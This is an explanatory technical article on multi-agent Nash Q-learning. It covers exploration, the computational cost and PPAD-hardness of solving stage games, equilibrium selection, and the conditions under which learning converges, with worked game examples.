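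In a second test, two players on a grid try to reach their targets at the same time. Players using neural networks instead of tables reached the Nash outcome every time after about 6,000 episodes. When players could see only their own position, they reached it about 15% of the time, so the variant still depends on a shared view of the state. Medhin and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover this variant, which learns in episodes and replays stored experience.

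Players can learn strategies that vary with the state even when the rewards don't depend on it, a side effect called spurious state dependence. These strategies may not be an equilibrium of the underlying matrix game.

The time saving could be large, although they report that their own implementation is "not much faster" than the full method. It solves four linear programs per iteration, one for each player in the current state and one for each player in the next. But each program only has to find the largest of a few numbers, so a direct search over $|A|$ entries would give the same result.

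A player who wants more than this could try to infer the other player's hidden actions from how the state changes. Medhin and colleagues derive such an estimate, which requires knowing the transition probabilities, and use it to compute a best response. They think this could help a player if only that player does it, but doubt that play would converge to an equilibrium if both did.

### Exploration, offline and online

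In the full method, the backup doesn't depend on why the agents chose $\vec a$. Its target uses the equilibrium at $s'$ regardless of what they play there, so they can act entirely at random during training. They do have to explore, because agents that always play the current equilibrium may keep repeating one joint action in a state and never correct the entries for the other joint actions.

A common rule is ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays its part of the equilibrium. With several agents, it matters whether they share the random draw. Ding's pseudocode draws once for both players, so they explore together. In the version Bab and Brafman describe, each agent draws separately, and they can't coordinate when to explore.

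Suppose five agents have five actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If a single draw decides whether all the agents explore, a joint action in which no agent plays its part of a pure equilibrium comes up with probability $0.1/5^5$, or once in 31,250 visits to the state on average. If each agent draws separately, all five must explore at the same time and each pick the right action, which happens with probability $(0.1/5)^5$, or about once in 312 million visits.

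Bab and Brafman's remedy, for games in which all agents receive the same reward, is to have all agents explore on a fixed schedule, playing the joint action they have tried least every $\lfloor 1/\varepsilon \rfloor$th move. They see the same history, so they can agree on that action without communicating, provided they all run the same program and break ties the same way. An outside opponent wouldn't follow the schedule.

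Whether exploration hurts performance depends on whether rewards earned during training count. In offline learning, as Hu and Wellman define it, the agents train first and only their performance afterwards matters. When training ends, the learner solves each state's stage game once more, stores the resulting strategies and can delete the Q-tables. In Hu and Wellman's two grid games, agents trained offline with Nash Q-learning were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than those trained with single-agent Q-learning. Both agents also did better when at least one of them used Nash Q-learning.

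When agents learn online, the rewards they earn during learning count, so random actions can lower their total reward. Hu and Wellman's online version balances exploration against playing the current equilibrium, and they report that this improved performance.

### Where the time goes

Ding's pseudocode calls the equilibrium solver twice per step, once to choose an action in $s$ and once to value $s'$. When $s' \neq s$, an implementation can save the second result and use it to act in $s'$, because the backup changes only entries for $s$. With this reuse, an update consists of writing $n$ entries, reading $n|A|^n$ entries to form the stage game, and solving for one equilibrium.

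The number of states doesn't affect the time, since a program can go straight to the entries for $s'$. With 5 actions per agent and 8 bytes per entry, as in the running example, the reading and writing come to:

| Agents | Entries written | Entries read | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 400 bytes |
| 5 | 5 | 15,625 | 125 KB |
| 8 | 8 | 3.1 million | 25 MB |
| 10 | 10 | 98 million | 781 MB |

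Suppose the computer reads 50 GB per second and runs a million plays per second. With five agents, reading one stage game takes 2.5 microseconds. Trying each of the 3.1 million combinations of state and joint action a thousand times then takes 2.2 hours of reading and 52 minutes of play. With ten agents, reading one stage game takes 16 milliseconds, and trying each combination a thousand times takes about 4,800 years of reading and 113 days of play.

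Storing each state's equilibrium doesn't help much. The backup changes one of a state's entries on every visit, so the stored equilibrium may be out of date by the next one. If the $n$ learners work separately, each repeats the whole calculation after every play.

All this happens before the solver runs. For two-player zero-sum games, Li and colleagues prove that the total running time of ME-Nash-QL is the number of plays times a polynomial in the number of joint actions, so each update takes polynomial time. No known Nash solver is guaranteed to run in polynomial time on general-sum games.

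## Solving the game inside each update, and what it costs

A Nash Q-learner must compute an equilibrium of the stage game at $s'$ after every play. If two agents in the running example try each of the 25,000 combinations of state and joint action a thousand times, the learner solves 25 million stage games. The time each solve takes depends on the number of agents, the number of actions they have, and whether their interests are directly opposed.

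### Two-player zero-sum games

If one agent's gain is the other's loss, a linear program solves the stage game. Agent 1 looks for the strategy with the best worst case. It chooses probabilities $\pi_1(a)$ and a number $v$, and makes $v$ as large as possible subject to

$$\sum_a \pi_1(a)\,Q_1(s',a,b) \ge v \quad \text{for every action } b \text{ of agent 2}$$

The game solved by hand earlier becomes zero-sum if agent 1 keeps its payoffs (3 and 0 in row 1, 0 and 1 in row 2) and agent 2 receives their negatives. If agent 1 plays row 1 with probability $p$, the constraints are $3p \ge v$ and $1-p \ge v$. The largest possible $v$ is 0.75, at $p = 1/4$. A matching program gives agent 2's strategy, and standard solvers return both strategies at once.

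The program has $|A|+1$ unknowns and one inequality for each of agent 2's actions, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Ding notes that several off-the-shelf libraries can solve it and uses ECOS, a convex optimisation solver, because it worked best. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so the backup is the same whichever one the solver returns.

With three agents, zero-sum rewards no longer make the game easier to solve. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a third agent that has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs, and solving this new game means solving the original.

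### Two-player general-sum games

In a general-sum game, agent 2 maximises its own payoff, which doesn't necessarily minimise agent 1's. The worst-case program therefore doesn't generally find a Nash equilibrium, but support enumeration and the Lemke–Howson algorithm do.

An agent's support is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. Once the program guesses both supports, it finds the probabilities by solving linear equations. Agent 1's probabilities must make agent 2 indifferent between the columns in agent 2's support, and agent 2's probabilities must make agent 1 indifferent between the rows in agent 1's support. The program then checks that no probability is negative and that neither agent could get a higher payoff from an action outside its support. If a check fails, it tries the next pair of supports.

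An agent with $|A|$ actions has $2^{|A|}-1$ possible supports. With 5 actions each, two agents have $31^2 = 961$ pairs of supports. With 10 actions each they have about a million pairs, and with 20 they have about $10^{12}$. If the game has no exact ties, both supports in an equilibrium have the same size, which reduces the 961 pairs in the 5-action case to 251.

Lemke–Howson avoids trying every pair by following a path. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The algorithm lets one chosen action break this rule and adjusts the strategies until it no longer does. In the general-sum game solved by hand earlier, agent 1's payoffs are 3 and 0 in row 1 and 0 and 1 in row 2, and agent 2's are 0 and 2 in row 1 and 2 and 0 in row 2. Starting from row 1, the algorithm takes four steps:

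1. Agent 1 plays row 1. Agent 2's best response is column 2.
2. Agent 2 plays column 2. Agent 1's best response to that is row 2, so row 1 is now in use without being a best response.
3. Agent 1 moves probability from row 1 to row 2 until another column becomes a best response. This happens at one half each, where column 1 ties with column 2.
4. Agent 2 moves probability from column 2 to column 1 until another row becomes a best response. When column 1 has probability 1/4, row 1 ties with row 2. Row 1 is a best response again, so the search ends.

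The result is the equilibrium found earlier, with $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1/4$. Each step is a pivot, the same kind of arithmetic that the simplex method uses for linear programs. Every point on the path has at most one neighbour behind it and one ahead, so the path can't loop and must end at an equilibrium. (Games with exact ties need a tie-breaking rule for this to hold.)

Savani and von Stengel constructed square games in which the number of steps on the Lemke–Howson path grows exponentially with $|A|$, whichever action the path starts from.

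The starting action can also determine which equilibrium the algorithm finds. In Chicken, if the algorithm starts with agent 1 daring, agent 2's best response is to yield, and daring is agent 1's best response to that, so the search ends at once in the equilibrium worth 5 to agent 1. If it starts with agent 1 yielding, it ends in the equilibrium worth 1 to agent 1. The solver therefore selects an equilibrium, even if nobody meant it to. Learners on separate machines need the same solver, starting action and tie-breaking rule to keep their tables identical.

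Finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding an arbitrary one. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives both agents at least a given payoff.

### Three or more agents

With three agents, the probability that the other two play a particular pair of actions is a product of two unknowns. The indifference conditions are therefore polynomial equations whose solutions can be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number.

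Suppose three firms each decide whether to enter a market. Entering pays 2 if both others stay out and 0 otherwise, and staying out pays 1. If each firm enters with probability $p$, entering earns $2(1-p)^2$ on average. The firms are indifferent when $(1-p)^2 = 1/2$, so $p = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, an irrational number close to 0.293. This game also has rational equilibria, in which one firm enters for certain and the others stay out, but some three-player games have only irrational equilibria. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium, because the equations for a given pair of supports are linear.

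Support enumeration still works in principle, with $(2^{|A|}-1)^n$ combinations of supports. With 5 actions per agent, a computer that tested a million combinations a second would need up to this long for a single stage game:

| Agents | Combinations of supports | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 961 | 1 millisecond |
| 3 | 29,791 | 30 milliseconds |
| 5 | 28.6 million | 29 seconds |
| 8 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 10 days |
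| 10 | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 26 years |

These times are optimistic for three or more agents, since each combination then requires solving polynomial equations. Even at the two-agent figure of a millisecond per solve, the 25 million solves in the running example take nearly 7 hours, while a simulator running a million plays a second needs only 25 seconds.

Programs for many agents therefore usually look for approximate equilibria. In fictitious play, each agent repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the others' past play. Gradient methods shift each agent's probabilities slightly towards the actions that currently have higher expected payoffs. Both methods can cycle instead of converging, so the program has to check how much each agent could still gain by deviating. A homotopy method starts from an altered game with an obvious equilibrium and tracks that equilibrium while gradually restoring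 the real payoffs.

### Large stage games and hard stage games

Size is one of two separate things that can make a stage game slow to solve. With $n$ agents and $|A|$ actions each, the game has $n|A|^n$ payoffs, so even a solver that needed only one operation per payoff would take time exponential in $n$. With ten agents and five actions each, it would perform about 98 million operations per update. A faster equilibrium algorithm can't avoid this exponential growth if it reads every payoff.

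The other difficulty is finding an equilibrium in a game of a given size, which matters even with two agents. If each agent has 1,000 actions, the payoffs at one state take up only 16 MB, and a computer can read them in a fraction of a millisecond. But a search over supports, the sets of actions each agent plays with positive probability, might have to check about $10^{602}$ pairs. The Lemke–Howson algorithm often finishes long before its worst case, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

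For two agents with 5 actions each, neither problem is serious, because the stage game has 50 payoffs and at most 961 pairs of supports to test. Solving it 25 million times takes a while, but each solve takes a bounded amount of time. With many agents and few actions, the main obstacle is the size of the game. The hardness results below describe how solving time grows with that size, so they matter most for agents with many actions.

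### PPAD and the end of the line

A Nash equilibrium always exists, so the only difficulty is finding it. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* defines End of the Line, the problem computer scientists use to measure this kind of difficulty.

There are $2^m$ points, each numbered with $m$ bits. That is too many to list, so two short programs describe how they connect. One returns a point's successor, and the other returns its predecessor. An arrow runs from $u$ to $v$ if $v$ is the successor of $u$ and $u$ is the predecessor of $v$. Each point then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the points form lines, loops and isolated dots. Point 0 has an arrow out but none in, so it is one end of a line. That line must have another end, and the task is to find any end other than point 0.

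Following the arrows from point 0 always leads to an end, but the line may contain up to $2^m$ points. With $m = 100$ and a billion steps per second, the walk could take 40 trillion years. An algorithm might use the two programs to find an end without walking, but no known algorithm does this in polynomial time for every case. Finding the other end of the line that starts at point 0, rather than just any end, is harder still. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

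PPAD is the class of search problems that one can translate into End of the Line in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a line from a known start, the steps before and after any point on the line are easy to compute, and every end other than the start is an equilibrium.

Surprisingly, the translation also works in reverse. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed how to turn any End of the Line problem into a game whose equilibria give a solution. Their games had more than two players, but Chen and Deng then proved the result for two. A polynomial-time method for finding two-player equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, which makes finding an equilibrium PPAD-complete.

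*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) summarises the known results for one-shot games. Finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for any number of players if the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for a class called FIXP. In a FIXP problem, the task is to find a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. If the function may multiply only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD, so the additional difficulty with three players comes from multiplying unknowns, as in the market-entry game.

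PPAD-completeness is evidence that a problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that solving it takes exponential time. A proof that PPAD problems need more than polynomial time would prove that P differs from NP. PPAD problems are also unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would imply that NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists don't believe.

More data wouldn't make equilibria easier to compute. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, distinguishes planning, where the model is known and the task is to compute a solution, from learning, where the agent must approximate one from samples. The PPAD results are about planning, so a Nash Q-learner with perfectly accurate tables would still face the same worst-case difficulty in each stage game.

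### Hardness of the whole stochastic game

Nash Q-learning is meant to find a Markov perfect equilibrium, not just an equilibrium of one stage game. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each agent's strategy depends only on the current state, and no agent can gain by changing its own strategy, from any starting state. In the running example, each agent has $5^{1000}$ deterministic strategies that depend only on the current state, so one might expect finding such an equilibrium to belong to a much harder complexity class than finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game.

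Deng, Li and colleagues proved that finding a Markov perfect equilibrium of a stochastic game to a stated accuracy is PPAD-complete, even if the required error is exponentially small. This puts the problem in the same complexity class as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. The general problem is at least as hard as the one-shot problem because a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state and a discount factor of 0.

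For the other half, they define a function that improves a set of strategies. For each agent, state and action, it computes how much the agent would gain by always playing that action in that state and keeping its strategy elsewhere. It adds any positive gain to the action's probability and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If no agent can gain, the function leaves the strategies unchanged, and Deng and colleagues show that its fixed points are exactly the Markov perfect equilibria. They also bound how fast the function can change:

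$$\frac{9\,n\,|S|^2|A|^2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound is polynomial in the number of states, although the number of deterministic strategies is exponential. This makes it possible to approximate the function closely enough to reduce the search for a fixed point to the End of the Line problem.

Restricting agents to pure (non-randomised) strategies doesn't make the task easier. According to the same article, deciding whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium in pure strategies is PSPACE-hard.

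Hansen and Nie studied games of perfect information, in which only one agent has a choice in each state. Each stage game is then trivial, because the agent in control simply takes the action with the largest entry in its own table. Yet they proved that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of the whole game is PPAD-complete for two players. (The hardness also covers stationary coarse correlated equilibria.)

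Solving each stage game quickly therefore doesn't guarantee a fast run. In these games, a Nash Q-learning update takes little computation beyond finding a maximum. If a polynomial number of such updates always led to a stationary equilibrium, a computer could simulate them and solve every PPAD problem efficiently. So unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, Nash Q-learning must sometimes need more than polynomially many updates or fail to reach such an equilibrium.

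Approximate equilibria can also be hard to compute. Hansen and Nie scale the rewards and discounted totals to lie between 0 and 1, and prove that the problem stays PPAD-hard for any fixed error below about 0.0006. Their proof doesn't rule out fast methods for larger errors. Earlier proofs showed hardness only for some unspecified small error.

A two-player perfect-information game with rational inputs always has a rational stationary equilibrium, which Lemke's algorithm, a relative of Lemke–Howson, can in principle compute. Hansen and Nie constructed such games with three players whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. They also showed that finding an exact stationary equilibrium with four players is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time method.

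### Is the running time exponential in states and actions?

Subramanian and colleagues are wrong that Nash Q-learning takes time exponential in the number of states, and their same claim about actions needs qualification. They argue that both hold even in a two-player game because the algorithm has to find a Nash equilibrium of each stage game.

The solver uses only one state's payoffs at a time, so the time per update doesn't depend on $|S|$. The number of states affects only how many updates the learner performs over a run. Backing up each table entry $k$ times takes $k|S||A|^n$ updates, which is linear in $|S|$. That many updates may not reach an equilibrium, because the whole stochastic game is hard to solve as the number of states grows. This difficulty exists even when the stage games are trivial, so it doesn't come from the stage-game solver.

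Support enumeration and Lemke–Howson both take time exponential in $|A|$ in the worst case, but nobody has proved that every algorithm must be this slow. For two-player zero-sum games, linear programming takes only polynomial time.

Subramanian and colleagues cite von Neumann's 1928 article for the exponential running time, but that article doesn't analyse running times. It proves the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games, which are now easy to solve. When Hu and Wellman published their method in 2003, the complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game was still an open question. The PPAD results came a few years later.

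The claim also omits the number of agents. Any method that reads the full stage game needs computation that grows exponentially with that number. In the table below, the actions column holds the number of agents fixed, and the agents column holds the number of actions fixed.

| Cost | Growth with states | Growth with actions per agent | Growth with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the tables | Linear | Polynomial | Exponential |
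| Reading one stage game | None | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Solving one two-player zero-sum game | None | Polynomial | Not applicable |
| Solving one general-sum game by support enumeration | None | Exponential | Exponential |
| Backing up every entry once, with support enumeration | Linear | Exponential | Exponential |

Subramanian and colleagues' comparison still holds in part. Their advisor-based learners don't solve for an equilibrium, so they avoid the solver's worst case, but they also don't compute the value of a Nash equilibrium at each update.

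### Trying easy equilibria first

A program can often avoid the slowest part of the search by first looking for pure equilibria, which only requires checking, for each joint action, whether any agent would gain by switching. In a two-player game with 5 actions each and independent random payoffs, there is at least one pure equilibrium about 72% of the time. Stage games in a real run aren't random, so the share may be quite different. For example, when every Q-value is 0 at the start, every joint action is an equilibrium.

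Checking for pure equilibria first changes which equilibrium the learner uses, because a game with a pure equilibrium may also have mixed ones. In Chicken, a program that does this will never use the mixed equilibrium.

### Reusing earlier solutions

A learner can also store the last equilibrium it found for each state. Those strategies may no longer be an equilibrium after the latest backup, but checking them can take far less computation than finding a new equilibrium.

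A backup to a cell can upset an equilibrium only if at most one agent's action in that cell lies outside that agent's equilibrium support. If two or more agents' actions do, no agent can reach the cell by changing only its own strategy. With five agents and five actions each, a backup can upset a pure equilibrium only in the equilibrium cell itself or in one of the four cells each agent can reach by deviating alone, which makes 21 of the 3,125 cells.

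If the agents mostly play the equilibrium, most backups will fall within those 21 cells. The check is still short because each agent compares only the 5 entries it can reach by changing its own action. This means reading 25 entries in all, compared with 15,625 for the whole stage game. With ten agents, it means reading 50 entries instead of 98 million. The check involves more cells when the equilibrium is mixed, and it involves every cell if every agent mixes over all its actions.

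When the old equilibrium fails the check, it can still be a starting point for the solver. Gradient methods can start from any strategies, and those from the last visit may be close to the new equilibrium. Lemke–Howson benefits less because its standard version begins from one of a fixed set of starting points. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes related work by Duan and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict equilibria and used its predictions to start a classical solver.

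Reuse makes the choice of equilibrium depend on history. A learner that starts with the equilibrium worth 1 to agent 1 in Chicken will keep it, while another learner may keep the one worth 5. Learners that see the same history and apply the same rules will still choose the same equilibrium.

### Accepting approximate equilibria

Early in training, the table entries are inaccurate, so an exact equilibrium of the current stage game is of limited use. A program can compute a rough equilibrium at first and more precise ones as the tables improve.

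In two-player zero-sum games, an approximate equilibrium is safe to use. If neither agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, the payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the game's true value. These errors accumulate through the backups to at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $9\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

In general-sum games, a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee an accurate value. Suppose agent 1 has only one action and agent 2 has two. The first gives agent 1 a reward of 10 and agent 2 a reward of 1, and the second gives them 0 and 0.99. The only exact equilibrium uses the first action and is worth 10 to agent 1. Agent 2 loses only 0.01 by playing the second action, so that is an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and it is worth 0 to agent 1. Agent 1's target would then be wrong by $10\gamma$. A learner that accepts approximate equilibria should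 therefore check how much the values vary across these equilibria, as well as how much the agents could gain by deviating.

For one-shot games, the worst-case time bounds for finding an approximate equilibrium are better when the allowed error $\varepsilon$ is larger. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that, for any fixed $\varepsilon$, every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each agent mixes over a number of actions that grows only with the logarithm of $|A|$. Searching through these strategies takes more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time. Hansen and Nie showed that fixing the error helps less in a whole stochastic game, where the problem can remain PPAD-hard.

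### Learning which solver to use

Iterative solvers have different strengths, and one that makes rapid progress early may later start to cycle. Sun and colleagues trained a system that chooses among seven of them while it works on a game. A neural network proposes initial strategies. After every 10 evaluations of the payoffs, a second network, the controller, either keeps the current solver or switches to another. Each solver keeps its memory while inactive, so it can resume where it stopped.

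They tested the system on two-player general-sum games with 3, 4 and 5 actions per player, using 1,024 new games of each size and a budget of 200 evaluations. Their measure was the Nash gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, averaged over the run. The baseline used an earlier version of the learned starting point and always ran the same solver, a gradient method called Optimistic. The reductions in the average gap were:

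| Change from the baseline | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better starting point only | 26.3% | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| Switching solvers only | 22.8% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 43.8% | 26.5% | 32.6% |

In a separate test set, a strong starting point worked best on typical games, while switching solvers helped more on the 5% that were hardest for the baseline. Monitoring the solve as it ran also helped. The controller's average gap was 12% to 15% lower than that of a system that examined the game once and chose a single solver for the whole run.

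Another controller was trained on games with up to 100 actions per player, without a learned starting point. Its average gap was 2% to 13% lower than any single solver's at every size tested. But on larger games it reached very small gaps less often than extragradient, one of the solvers it could choose from. A learner that needs an accurate equilibrium might therefore do better with extragradient alone.

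These gains don't necessarily make a Nash Q-learner faster. A lower average gap doesn't guarantee a shorter running time, and the evaluation count excludes the time the networks take. Sun and colleagues report that when the payoffs are already in memory, the networks save more time than they add only in some cases. A Nash Q-learner's payoffs are always in memory because they are its table entries.

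The small games in the main test are also easy to solve exactly. In a 5 × 5 game, 200 evaluations require about 10,000 multiplications. Testing all 251 pairs of equal-sized supports takes roughly as many and gives an exact equilibrium if the game has no ties. Learned switching is more useful when each agent has dozens of actions, which makes support enumeration impractical. Sun and colleagues leave games with many players for future work. Even if the best solver were always chosen, it would still have to process all $n|A|^n$ payoffs.

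## Telling whether a run is converging

A Nash Q-learning run can fail to converge even if the solver returns an exact equilibrium every time. The update for each state uses the values of the states that follow it, so an error can grow as it spreads. Hu and Wellman proved that errors shrink under certain conditions, but few games meet them. Anyone who runs the method on another game has to judge convergence from the run itself.

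### Conditions that guarantee convergence

As in ordinary Q-learning, the agents must try every joint action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink at the right pace. The other conditions concern two kinds of equilibrium, global optima and saddle points. In a global optimum, every agent gets the highest payoff that any joint strategy could give it. In a saddle point, no agent gains by deviating and no agent loses if the others deviate.

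Hu and Wellman's theorem covers two cases. In the first, every stage game that comes up during learning has a global optimum, and every update uses it. In the second, every such game has a saddle point, and every update uses that.

The matching game from the background section has a global optimum, and rock-paper-scissors has a saddle point. Chicken has neither, because its agents get their highest payoffs in different cells, and in each of its equilibria at least one agent gets a lower payoff if the other dares instead.

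The conditions work because they limit how far an error in the table can move a state's value. Suppose every entry is within 10 of its correct value. At a global optimum, an agent's value is its largest entry for that state, so it is also off by at most 10. At a saddle point, the value is the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and the same limit applies. The value of the next state is therefore off by at most 10, and discounting shrinks this error.

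If the largest error is 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, one exact backup of every entry reduces it to 9, and 44 rounds bring it below 0.1. A backup that shrinks errors by a fixed factor is called a contraction. A real learner sees one random next state at a time, which adds noise, but lowering the learning rate over time averages the noise out.

### Bowling's objection

The 1998 version of the proof let each stage game have either kind of equilibrium. Bowling objected in 2000 that a learner could then move between the two kinds, and that the backup would no longer be a contraction. Two similar games show the problem:

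| | Game A, column 1 | Game A, column 2 | Game B, column 1 | Game B, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 10, 10 | 8, 11 | 11, 11 | 9, 10 |
| **Row 2** | 11, 8 | 9, 9 | 10, 9 | 8, 8 |

Each game has exactly one equilibrium. In game A it is row 2 and column 2, a saddle point worth 9 to each agent. In game B it is row 1 and column 1, a global optimum worth 11. The games' entries differ by at most 1, but their equilibrium values differ by 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 at one state becomes an error of 1.8 at the state before it.

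The jump can be much larger. In an earlier example, agent 2 earned 1 from an action that gave agent 1 a reward of 10, and 0.99 from an action that gave agent 1 nothing. Swapping agent 2's payoffs changes each by only 0.01, but it turns a global optimum into a saddle point and cuts agent 1's value from 10 to 0.

Hu and Wellman's 2003 article repaired the proof by requiring the same kind of equilibrium throughout. This matters even within a single game. In Stag Hunt, hunting stag together is a global optimum worth 4 to each hunter, and hunting hare together is a saddle point worth 3. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other still gets 3. A learner that switched between the two equilibria would change the state's value even if the table stayed the same.

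### Why the conditions rarely hold

Two classes of game meet the conditions easily. If all agents receive the same rewards and start with the same tables, the tables stay identical, so the joint action with the largest entry is a global optimum. If two agents have opposite rewards and start with opposite tables, every stage game stays zero-sum and so has a saddle point. Shoham and colleagues found it hard to think of other natural cases.

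They also pointed out that the conditions apply to every intermediate table. A game whose final stage games meet the conditions can still violate them during learning, which is hard to check in advance. If two agents with 5 actions each had independent random payoffs, their largest payoffs would fall in the same cell in only 1 stage game in 25. The theorem requires them to share a cell in every stage game the learner meets, unless every stage game has a saddle point instead.

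### Stage games with several equilibria

Outside these classes, the result often depends on the equilibrium selector. Suppose the stage game at $s'$ is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Agent 1 receives 2 in the equilibrium at row 1, column 1, and 1 in the equilibrium at row 2, column 2. In the mixed equilibrium, agent 1 plays row 1 with probability 2/3, agent 2 plays column 1 with probability 1/3, and each agent has an expected payoff of 2/3.

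Two learners that each select the equilibrium best for their own agent fill their tables differently, as in the earlier Chicken example. Suppose a joint action leads to $s'$ with no immediate reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Learner 1's entries for that action settle at 1.8 for agent 1 and 0.9 for agent 2, while learner 2's settle at 0.9 and 1.8. When the agents reach $s'$, they play row 1 and column 2, and both get 0.

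More plays don't correct this, because the targets don't include what the agents go on to earn at $s'$. Both sets of tables stop changing, so each learner appears to have converged.

A shared selector prevents the disagreement but can still be unstable. Both pure equilibria here have a total payoff of 3, so under a rule that picks the highest total, an error of 0.01 in the table determines which one is picked, and agent 1's value jumps between 2 and 1. A rule that always picks row 1 and column 1 when that pair is an equilibrium avoids the jumps, because the pair remains an equilibrium when the entries change slightly.

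### Games the Q-values can't solve

In some games, even perfectly accurate tables don't contain enough information to find a stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed this in 2005 with games in which the agents take turns. In one of them, agent 1 acts alone in state 1 and agent 2 acts alone in state 2. The acting agent can either keep play in the same state or move it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.75.

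The table gives the rewards and equilibrium Q-values (agent 1's come first). The last column gives the rewards of a second game, which differ in two places:

| Move | Rewards | Q-values | Rewards in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1, 0 | 4, 4 | 1, 0.25 |
| State 1, send | 0, 3 | 4, 6 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, keep | 3, 1 | 7, 4 | 3, 1 |
| State 2, send | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 0.25 |

In the only stationary equilibrium of the first game, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12. In the second game, agent 1 sends with probability 1/2 and agent 2 still with probability 5/12. Both games have the same Q-values, so no rule that uses only Q-values can return the right strategy for each.

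The stage games do not determine the strategy because the agent in control is indifferent. Agent 1 expects 4 from either move in state 1, so any probability of sending gives an equilibrium of that stage game. The right probability makes agent 2 indifferent in state 2, and it depends on the rewards as well as the Q-values.

A solver that breaks the ties arbitrarily can return a poor strategy. For example, if agent 1 always sends and agent 2 always keeps, agent 2 gets a discounted total of 4 from state 2, but it could get 5.14 by always sending. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, avoid this problem by searching for strategies and values together instead of deriving the strategies from the values.

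### A guarantee for games with a last step

If every episode ends after at most $H$ steps, a weaker condition is enough for convergence. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this for agents whose goals concern a whole episode, such as reaching a target without ever colliding. Each agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it met its goal and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of success. (For an agent that wants an event to be rare, the rewards are reversed.)

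The state has to include the number of steps elapsed and each agent's progress towards its goal, which a small automaton tracks. The strategies can therefore depend on time, and an equilibrium in such strategies always exists. One can construct it by solving the stage games of the last step first and working backwards.

The proof of convergence follows the same order, starting with the last decision. Entries for that decision are averages of the known rewards at the end of an episode, so they converge. If the values selected from those entries also converge, the error in the targets one step earlier shrinks to zero, so the entries for that step converge too. The argument repeats back to the first step. It doesn't need a contraction, because each step depends only on later ones.

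The crucial assumption is that the selected values are continuous. As the errors in a stage game's payoffs shrink to zero, the errors in the values the selector returns must also shrink to zero. This assumption has to hold only at the correct stage games, whereas Hu and Wellman's conditions apply to every game met during learning. It holds if all equilibria of the correct stage game have the same values, or if the selector's strategies change continuously.

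Under this assumption and the usual ones about learning rates and repeated visits, the most any agent could gain by deviating tends to zero. The strategies may still never settle, because the learner can keep switching between equilibria with equal payoffs.

The assumption can still fail in simple games. In their experiments, Adalat and colleagues select the equilibrium with the highest total value and break ties by choosing the one with the highest minimum value. In the two-by-two game above, the pure equilibria tie on both measures, so an arbitrarily small error can change the selected values. The theorem also gives no bound on how many plays are needed.

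### Experiments on small grids

Hu and Wellman tested Nash Q-learning on two games in which two agents move around a 3×3 grid. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) reuses these games and describes their rules. The agents start in two corners of the same row, and if both try to enter the same cell, other than a shared goal, they bounce back. In the first game they have different goals. In the second they share a goal, and moving up from either starting cell succeeds only half the time. Moving sideways into the cell between them always succeeds if only one agent tries it.

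Both games produced stage games that violated the conditions for convergence. Learning still converged consistently in the first game, which has several equilibria but only one set of equilibrium Q-values. It sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three sets. Zehfroosh and Tanner cite a success rate of 79% for that game.

The contrast fits the continuity condition better than it fits the original conditions. If all equilibria have the same values, it doesn't matter which one the solver returns.

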